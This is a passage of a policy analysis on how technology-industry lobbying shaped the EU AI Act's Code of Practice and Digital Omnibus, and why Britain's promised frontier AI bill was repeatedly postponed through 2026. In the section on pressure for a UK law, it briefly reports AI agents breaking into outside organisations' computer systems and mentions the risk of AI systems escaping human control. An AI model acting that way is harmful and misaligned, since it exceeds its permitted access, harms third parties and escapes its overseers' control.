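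The copyright rules changed in a similar way. An earlier draft required providers to investigate whether datasets they got from others respected copyright. The third draft asked them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also dropped a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright, and instead asked providers to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

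This is stronger evidence of influence than most lobbying leaves, because the companies asked for a specific change and the drafters then made it. But it doesn't show why they made it. Discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, and other EU laws already prohibit much of it, so the drafters might have moved it without any lobbying. In March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and the member states had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

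The final Code requires signatories always to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not one of the four, but signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Companies did not get everything they wanted in the Code, which generally expects signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models. It makes exceptions when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code thus partly restored the outside checks that negotiators had dropped from the Act in 2023.

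### Who signed the Code

Before the Code was finished, Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

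Meta was still bound by the AI Act after it refused to sign the Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* explains that a company outside the Code has to show another way that it meets the same duties, which takes more work. Andrews' *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A threat not to sign was therefore most useful during the drafting, when the Commission still needed the companies' support.

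### The July 2025 letter asking for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, more than 45 European business leaders asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted to delay these duties and the high-risk rules due in August 2026, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). The signatories included the founders of Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, as well as Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and Siemens Energy.

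They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition formed by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral. The firm's European head, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, had helped organise the 2023 letter against the foundation-model rules.

Some of the companies had specific complaints. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French company that makes software for online shops, told Sifted that Mirakl was comfortable with 90% of the Act. But a company that substantially modifies an AI system it has bought takes on the heavier duties of a provider, and Weber said nobody could define a substantial modification. He also worried that regulators in 27 countries would interpret the Act differently. Clearer guidance could solve the definition problem without a two-year pause.

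Mistral asked for the delay but still prepared to comply by signing the Code. Roland Busch, chief executive of Siemens AG (a separate company from Siemens Energy), and Christian Klein, head of the software company SAP, wanted more than a delay. They called in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* for the EU to revise its AI rules. Siemens puts AI into factory equipment, so the rules for industrial products affect it more directly than those for model developers do.

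The French and German governments asked for less than the companies did. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, they called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. They did not ask to delay the duties on general-purpose models, which both had tried to keep out of the Act two years earlier.

The Commission at first rejected any pause. At the end of October it still denied considering one (Euronews, 2025). Three weeks later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

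### How the Digital Omnibus became law

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. For the AI Act, it proposed to start the high-risk rules only once standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. While preparing the package, it held five workshops called "reality checks". Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

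Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It wanted fixed start dates so that companies could plan, and a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban became a priority after users of Musk's chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised deepfakes within days at the start of the year, according to Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026).

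Talks between Parliament and the member states broke down in late April over industrial AI, specifically how far the Act should apply to products that already had their own safety laws. On the night of 6 May, the two sides reached a deal that exempted machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements and let the Commission limit overlapping requirements for other products.

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started. Without it, companies would have faced rules for which many standards did not yet exist.

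The table lists the main changes. Most details come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the machinery deadline comes from Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Both are client guides written by law firms.

| Effect | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
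| Postponed | High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Postponed | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Postponed | National schemes for testing new AI under supervision | Due by 2 August 2026 | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| Weakened | Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
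| Weakened | AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | Commission must write separate rules by 2 August 2028 |
| Weakened | AI in other regulated products | High-risk rules apply alongside product laws | Commission may limit the high-risk rules where product laws protect people equally well |
| Weakened | Meaning of "safety component", which helps decide what counts as high-risk | Broad definition | Leaves out AI that only assists users or improves performance, if its failure creates no safety risk |
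| Unchanged | Duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Unchanged | Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | From 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Added | Ban on nudifier apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | From December 2026 |
| Added | AI Office supervision of AI systems | Systems whose developer also made the underlying model | Also covers systems and models from different companies in one group, and AI in very large platforms and search engines |

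Parliament and the member states rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage training. It had also wanted to exempt companies from registering systems used in sensitive areas if they had judged those systems not to be high-risk. The final law keeps both requirements but weakens the training duty and simplifies registration.

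Köver reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised the exemption for machinery and warned that the Commission could use its new power to remove more products from the Act without new legislation. The law allows the Commission to limit the Act in this way only where doing so does not reduce protection, so the effect of this power depends largely on how strictly the Commission applies that condition.

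### Duties on general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone or weaken the duties on general-purpose models, although the July 2025 letter had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

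On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

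The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers well. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). A company whose lobbying fails to change a duty can still benefit if the regulator rarely checks compliance.

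### Lobbying budgets in Brussels

The 23 biggest lobbying spenders in the tech industry declare a combined €73 million a year for lobbying the EU institutions, 58% more than in 2020, according to LobbyControl. These are the companies and trade associations that declared at least €1 million each as of 11 May 2026. The table lists the companies for which LobbyControl reports both a current budget and the change since 2020.

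| Company | 2020 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €4.25 million | At least €10 million |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €9 million |
| Apple | €2 million | €8 million |
| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million |
| Qualcomm | €1.25 million | €4.5 million |

Meta spends roughly as much on lobbying in Washington in six months as it declares for Brussels in a year.

A much higher figure, €151 million a year, covers the whole digital sector, including companies with small budgets. It was €113 million in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobbying spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Neither total separates AI from other subjects such as advertising, competition and app stores. Companies declare their own budgets, and the register has too few staff to check them properly. LobbyControl left out 16 of the 189 corporate entries of €1 million or more because the amounts seemed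 implausibly high, and it suspects other companies of declaring too little.

In the first half of 2025, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and AI was the most common subject, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies. SOMO also counts an average of two meetings per working day with members of the European Parliament.

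### Pressure from the American government

The American government has opposed EU technology rules much more openly since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI. The same month, Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax or fine American technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, reports that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April, calling the Code of Practice too burdensome and urging the Commission to pause the AI Act.

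Companies encouraged this pressure. Joel Kaplan of Meta said at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the company would seek Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. About a week later, Mark Zuckerberg asked US senators to push back against the EU's laws, LobbyControl reports. American companies can thus lobby Brussels through their home government, much as Mistral and Aleph Alpha did through theirs in 2023, but the US government can also threaten the EU's trade.

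SOMO concludes that the pressure is working. The clearest sign is a delayed fine under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. According to LobbyControl, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened in March 2026 to postpone the €1 billion fine for Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

The evidence on the AI Act is weaker. The Commission published the Code less than three months after the American letter and let the duties on general-purpose models start on time, even though they fall mainly on American companies. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. But the fine for Google shows that a threat can also work later, when the Commission decides whether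 to punish an American company.

### Did industry win?

Campaign groups see the Omnibus as a victory for the largest technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the companies' lobbying positions and finds that they match closely. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) calls the wider package an "unprecedented rollback of rights online".

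The match between the industry's positions and the change is weak evidence that lobbying caused it, because many others wanted it too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay, which are that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check high-risk systems. National leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Two months earlier, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the AI Act in a report on Europe's competitiveness. Draghi consulted several large technology companies and only one consumer organisation, according to SOMO, so lobbying may have influenced the political mood as well as the law itself.

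Many companies think they got very little. Firms told Politico that the EU's simplification drive was too slow, costly and complicated, though their complaints covered many laws besides the AI Act (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). According to LobbyControl, Meta wrote in a lobbying paper that the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a "complete overhaul of Europe's digital rulebook". Companies have a reason to sound dissatisfied if they expect another round of negotiations.

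The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, has no such obvious reason. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). White & Case similarly advises clients that the delay does not materially reduce the work they must do.

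That is mostly right about the requirements, but it understates the effect of the delay. For 16 more months, a company can sell software that ranks job applicants without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, and applicants it wrongly rejects cannot rely on them. Machinery manufacturers also gained a lasting change. The AI part of the Omnibus therefore most benefited companies that build or use high-risk systems, many of them European, rather than the frontier developers whose models the Act regulates directly.

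Frontier developers could gain more from the data-protection part of the package, which is not yet law and would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Early in 2026 a group of member states tried to undo much of what the Commission had proposed. In March a Meta lobbyist who had heard about this emailed a Danish official to ask for a conversation. By late October the Council had restored many of the proposals, with support from Germany and Ireland, according to *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026). Parliament still has to agree.

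## Industry access to British ministers and the postponed AI bill

The Guardian found that technology companies had 639 meetings with British ministers in the two years to October 2025. Google had more than 100 of them, while child safety groups together had 75 meetings. During that period, Labour won a general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026, its government had not introduced a bill, and the business secretary was arguing against one.

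### What the meeting counts include

*Revealed*, an investigation by Democracy for Sale, a newsletter about money and influence in British politics, counted 161 meetings in Labour's first six months in office. Both counts average about six meetings a week, but they cover different people.

| | The Guardian | Democracy for Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two years to October 2025 | July–December 2024 |
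| Government side | Ministers | Ministers, and senior officials in two departments |
| Industry side | Technology companies | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and two lobby groups |
| Meetings | 639 | 161 |
| Meetings with Google | More than 100 | 46 |

Democracy for Sale's total includes 47 meetings with officials. Ministers had 114, or between four and five a week. Of these, 90 were with the five companies and 24 were with the lobby groups TechUK and the Startup Coalition. The count leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, although a law on the most powerful models would affect them more than it would Apple. The Guardian's period begins about nine months before Labour took office, so its total partly covers the previous Conservative government.

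Researchers build such counts from departments' quarterly lists, which omit most informal contact. The counts also give a short introductory call the same weight as a long negotiation. The companies had other matters to discuss with ministers, including online safety, competition, tax and government contracts, so the totals don't measure how often anyone mentioned an AI bill.

The ratio of more than eight to one compares a whole industry with child safety groups, which are only one part of civil society. Including consumer groups, digital rights campaigners and AI safety organisations would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

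Neither count covers the current government. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and departments have until the end of December to publish records of the meetings his ministers held up to September.

### Conversations with Google and Amazon

Democracy for Sale also obtained official notes of some meetings through freedom-of-information requests. On 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after the election, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for 25 minutes. They discussed using AI in public services, and Hassabis agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". The following January, he took on a formal advisory role in the government's AI plan.

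One of the companies that the promised law would cover was therefore advising on it while ministers were still deciding its contents. The passage does not record what Hassabis advised. He is one of the few heads of a frontier developer to have said that slower progress might be better, so he may not have asked for weaker rules.

In September 2024 Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held a call with executives from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The head of AWS asked about the Competition and Markets Authority, which was then examining both that business and Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Kyle called himself the "sector's champion" and offered to speak up for Amazon. The authority dropped the Anthropic inquiry before the end of September.

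Anthropic's British turnover was too small to bring the investment under the merger rules, so the authority had a legal reason for its decision, even though the timing looks bad. It also continued its cloud inquiry, which recommended in July 2025 that special rules be considered for Amazon and Microsoft. The clearer sign of political pressure came in January 2025, when Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, became the authority's interim chair. Ministers had reportedly pushed out his predecessor because they wanted a regulator more focused on growth.

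The technology department told Democracy for Sale that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector" and would always act in the public interest. In the House of Lords, Baroness Jones, a Labour minister, called the claim that the government listened only to big technology companies "as unfair as it is unfounded". They have a point about the meetings themselves, because a minister who wants to regulate frontier models has to talk to the few companies that build them.

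Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, said many people in civil society found this government harder to talk to about technology than the last one. UKAI, a trade association for British AI businesses, has complained that ministers focus too much on the largest technology companies and too little on smaller ones.

Small AI companies do not always want the same law as large ones. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model may want the developer to be liable for the model's faults. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A government that hears mainly from developers is likely to hear much less about that problem.

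### Partnerships and promised investment

The government made agreements with three frontier developers in 2025: Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July, and Google in July and December. In a memorandum of understanding that is not legally binding, OpenAI agreed to explore uses of its models in areas such as education, justice and security, to consider investing in British data centres, and to share technical information with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's memorandum also covers public services and work with AISI. Google's agreements cover training civil servants, replacing old government computer systems and using AI in scientific research.

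These agreements give developers regular contact with officials and an early view of what departments may want to buy. They also make a dispute more damaging for ministers, who have presented the partnerships as achievements and could lose some of the promised help. None of the agreements prevents Parliament from regulating the companies.

Promised investment gives ministers a larger reason to avoid a dispute. The technology department credited the government with securing £44 billion of AI investment in about a year, according to Democracy for Sale. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Such announcements usually cover several years and can include spending a company had already planned, so the totals overstate how much investment a new law could put at risk.

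### Former politicians and the Tony Blair Institute

AI companies have hired several former senior British ministers. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, worked for Meta from 2018 until early 2025 and became its head of global affairs. Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, fifteen months after his term as prime minister ended, and said he would give his pay to charity. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI to lead its work with governments around the world.

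Clegg led the Liberal Democrats, and Sunak and Osborne are Conservatives, so none of them has obvious influence over a Labour government. But they know how ministers make decisions and whom to call, and they can help companies gain access in other countries.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, has closer ties to the current government. He advised Starmer on AI and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government adopted in January 2025. Democracy for Sale reported that he had almost 500 private business interests, mainly in technology and AI, while he held his government role. In 2026 he took a global lobbying job with Anthropic but planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI.

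Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September that this "creates a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks what checks the government made beforehand and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Clifford could leave the room when ARIA discusses a competitor's grant, but that would not help if he had already learned from other ARIA work which research looked promising.

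The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, advises governments and publishes a great deal on AI. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, whose foundation has given or pledged about £257 million since 2021. Oracle sells cloud computing to governments and AI developers, so it gains when they use more AI. The Institute says its donors do not control its policy work.

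On frontier AI, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls a narrow safety bill one initial part of the action needed. It also argues that AISI should be an independent technical body and not become a regulator. On copyright, the Institute backed a rule letting developers train on protected work unless the owner objected.

The government has delivered neither the safety bill nor the copyright rule. The Institute also campaigned for years for digital identity cards, which Starmer adopted and Burnham scrapped in his first week, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). The Institute therefore has a mixed record of changing British law, despite its money and connections.

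### How the AI bill slipped, 2024–2026

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Frontier developers had already made voluntary promises to test their models and let governments examine them. According to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, Kyle said before the election that Labour would put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make the developers release their safety data. That would have been a fairly mild restriction, because developers would have had to keep doing what they said they were doing, and the promise did not require them to get a licence.

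The new government's first chance to start was the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation. Starmer had been expected to include an AI bill but removed it at the last minute for undisclosed reasons, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer what's next for AI in the UK*. Edwards and Bond noted that day, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, that the speech said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said the law would come within the next year.

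#### Vance's Paris speech

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Most of his specific complaints were about EU laws.

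Britain and the United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries supported. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security, and denied that it was following the United States. Three days later it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise crime and national security, and signed its agreement with Anthropic.

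Later that month, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Labour sources told the newspaper that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 but that it would not now reach Parliament before the summer. Ministers also feared that the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

#### From a short bill to no bill

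By June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and he put it off until the next session of Parliament. He never introduced it. Starmer moved him to the business department that September and made Liz Kendall technology secretary.

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, is the most recent. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists the bills, including ones on nationalising the steel industry and building railways in northern England, but no AI bill. The speech spread digital policy across many bills, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

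One of those bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, was meant to relax rules for companies. It would create "sandboxes", controlled settings where businesses can test new products, including AI, according to DLA Piper's *UK The King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026).

Three weeks later Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had twice introduced an AI regulation bill, led a short debate on the subject in the House of Lords. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records, includes a call to end the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach". Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said AI could increase productivity and growth and needed to be used securely.

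### The copyright dispute

British artists and publishers were much more successful at stopping a change that AI developers wanted than at getting new duties imposed on developers. Under existing law, a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission to copy copyrighted work. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on such work unless its owner opted out, and called this its preferred option. Google and OpenAI wanted a broader exception.

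Musicians, writers and newspapers objected that they would have to find and stop each use of their work, often without knowing it was happening. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, and national newspapers ran the same message on their front pages. Elton John and Paul McCartney joined the campaign. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chairs the Commons culture committee, called the plan "the biggest copyright heist in history", according to Democracy for Sale.

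The campaigners also had a bill they could amend, the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed an amendment requiring developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government has no majority in the Lords, and peers voted for versions of her amendment several times. The Commons, where Labour has a large majority, removed it each time.

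The bill became law in June 2025 without the disclosure duty, but ministers had to promise a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects. Kyle said he regretted naming a preferred option so early. In the government's analysis of answers to its online consultation, 3% supported the opt-out plan and 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Campaigners had encouraged people to respond, so the figures reflect the campaign's ability to mobilise supporters rather than public opinion. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

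#### Why access was not enough

Google met ministers frequently but did not get the exception it wanted, probably mainly because the existing law favoured the artists. To change it, the government had to take a bill through both Houses in public, and opponents could attack it at every stage. Supporters of frontier AI rules, by contrast, need ministers to introduce a bill, and ministers can disappoint them by doing nothing. Company access is therefore likely to be more useful for preventing a new British law than for getting one.

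The artists had other advantages. Creative industries add more than £120 billion a year to the British economy, so ministers could not treat the dispute as a choice between growth and caution. Many voters know and like the musicians who complained. Newspapers had a financial interest in the outcome, which may have won the campaign more coverage than an AI safety bill would get.

Losing may also have done the developers fairly little harm. British copyright law covers copying that takes place in Britain, and most large developers train their models elsewhere. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Getty Images, which sued the image-model developer Stability AI in London, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the finished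 model was an illegal copy. A company that can train in America and sell in Britain has less reason to fight hard over British training rules.

### Burnham's ministers and the position in December 2026

Burnham replaced almost everyone responsible for AI policy. Kendall left the government in July 2026, and Burnham dismissed Kyle and abolished the technology department (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Jonathan Reynolds now runs an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Lisa Nandy is responsible for digital and culture policy. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old technology department had still not been assigned to another department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

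Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, stayed on when Burnham took over from Starmer and now attends Cabinet. Less than two weeks earlier, on 8 July, he had represented Starmer's government before MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

#### The claim that Britain has banned superintelligence

At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to Breese, he argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

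John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train lawfully on its own material or on work it has licensed. If it copies other work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing the cost of licensing enough data.

A ban on superintelligence would also have to deal with systems from abroad. Copyright law does not stop an American company from building one and offering it to British customers. Britain also lacks data centres, but the government is trying to change that. Narayan's remark shows how a minister can use copyright, which campaigners defended for quite different reasons, as an argument against an AI safety law.

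#### Pressure for a law

Calls for binding rules grew in the autumn. AI agents had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations, and Breese reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over what he saw as AI companies' failure to act responsibly. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan sounded more open to legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but added that the government would not "look to law alone" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but did not propose making that a legal duty.

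The government instead offered to consider AI measures through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced in November 2025 to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at the risk of AI systems escaping human control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Such measures could help a hospital respond to an attack by an AI agent, but they would not require a developer to test the agent before releasing it.

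The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose MPs come from three parties, identified ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The government has no legal power to examine a model or to stop one, and developers have no duty to report incidents. There are also gaps in independent checks on safety claims, controls on how developers use models inside their own companies, liability, and whistleblower protection. Closing several of these gaps would go well beyond Labour's manifesto promise.

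On 30 November Burnham told MPs to see that day as the "start of a new conversation about AI". He read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before, which warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also said that the world was at a tipping point and that AI needed guardrails (ABC News, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). His main plan is to use Britain's 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to develop a global code on AI.

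The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, then called for testing before release to become normal practice. But on 6 December Reynolds told the BBC that he opposed a new law to regulate or slow frontier AI, although Labour had promised a law in 2024. He also rejected making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). In the same interview, he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

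### Explanations for the delay

The government's wish to stay close to Washington is the best explanation for the delay in February 2025, because Labour sources gave it as a reason at the time. It cannot explain why the bill was left out of the King's Speech in July 2024, because Joe Biden was still president and his administration had its own reporting rules for frontier developers. It also became less convincing in 2026, when the American government began controlling the release of some models itself. A British testing law would now be much less out of step with American policy than in February 2025, when Vance gave his speech.

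Reynolds gave a different reason connected with America. He feared that if Britain took a legal step, it might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator, according to Constantin, who cites the Guardian. AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to examine its Mythos models early, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). AISI also recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test.

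How likely a company is to leave Britain depends on what the law requires. Most of the main American developers still sell their models in the EU, which has had binding duties for them since August 2025, and California and New York also have safety laws. A British law with roughly the same requirements would add little work, so companies would have little reason to give up a large market. They would be more likely to leave if Britain alone required something much stricter, because it has far fewer customers than the EU. Reynolds's argument is therefore much weaker against the law Labour promised than against a licence requirement or a ban.

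Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It could, but those terms would not control what developers do in America. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails only if the United States and China join in. National rules need not hinder that effort, and Britain might find it easier to ask other countries for binding rules if it had its own.

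The government's hopes for economic growth fit the whole period better than American pressure does. Two University of Oxford researchers wrote in the New Statesman that ministers seemed to fear "hobbling a potential cash cow" (Jirotka and Grieman (2025)). The human rights committee found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps on national security. The 2026 King's Speech offered sandboxes but no AI bill, which fits that focus on growth. But Labour promised both growth and AI rules in its manifesto, so the wish for growth alone does not explain why it gave up the rules.

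It is unclear whether the postponements have helped growth. Critch and Luke (2025), in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, blame Britain's difficulties on shortages of computing power, energy infrastructure, good data and skills. Requiring a few American developers to report their safety tests would not noticeably worsen any of these shortages. The business committee goes further and argues that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

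Copyright probably held up the bill between June 2025 and May 2026. Once Kyle had decided to cover AI safety and copyright in one bill, he could not introduce it without choosing between AI companies and artists. The government dropped its preferred copyright policy in March 2026 and had nothing to replace it when it wrote the King's Speech. A separate safety bill would have avoided the problem, and ministers could have returned to that plan at any time.

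Changes of minister may also have slowed the bill. Kyle, Kendall and Reynolds have each held the main responsibility since 2024, and Burnham's reorganisation left some officials without a department. New ministers often want to review what they inherit. This could explain a few months of delay in autumn 2026, but by December Reynolds was arguing against the law, not asking for more time.

It is harder to say how much company lobbying contributed. Google and other developers had frequent access to ministers, and they benefit from voluntary promises, which they can reinterpret or drop. Kyle asked the head of one of them for advice on legislation, but the AI bill was already missing from the King's Speech a week before that meeting. The companies may have influenced Labour earlier, since Kyle visited Amazon's headquarters while in opposition. However, no published note shows any company asking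 for the bill to be dropped.

Companies may not have needed to ask ministers to postpone the bill. Ministers wanted the companies' investment, help with public services and early access to their models, and could guess that a law might put some of this at risk. That risk would make an official cautious even if no lobbyist had made a threat. Reynolds's explanation fits this account well, because it depends on how developers might respond to a law.

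The fear about AISI's access could also be an argument for legislation. While testing is voluntary, a developer can end it at any time. The American government could restrict it too, as it showed in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. With a legal right to test any frontier model sold in Britain, developers could refuse only by no longer selling those models to British customers, though the American government could still restrict access.

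## What research finds about money, access and policy

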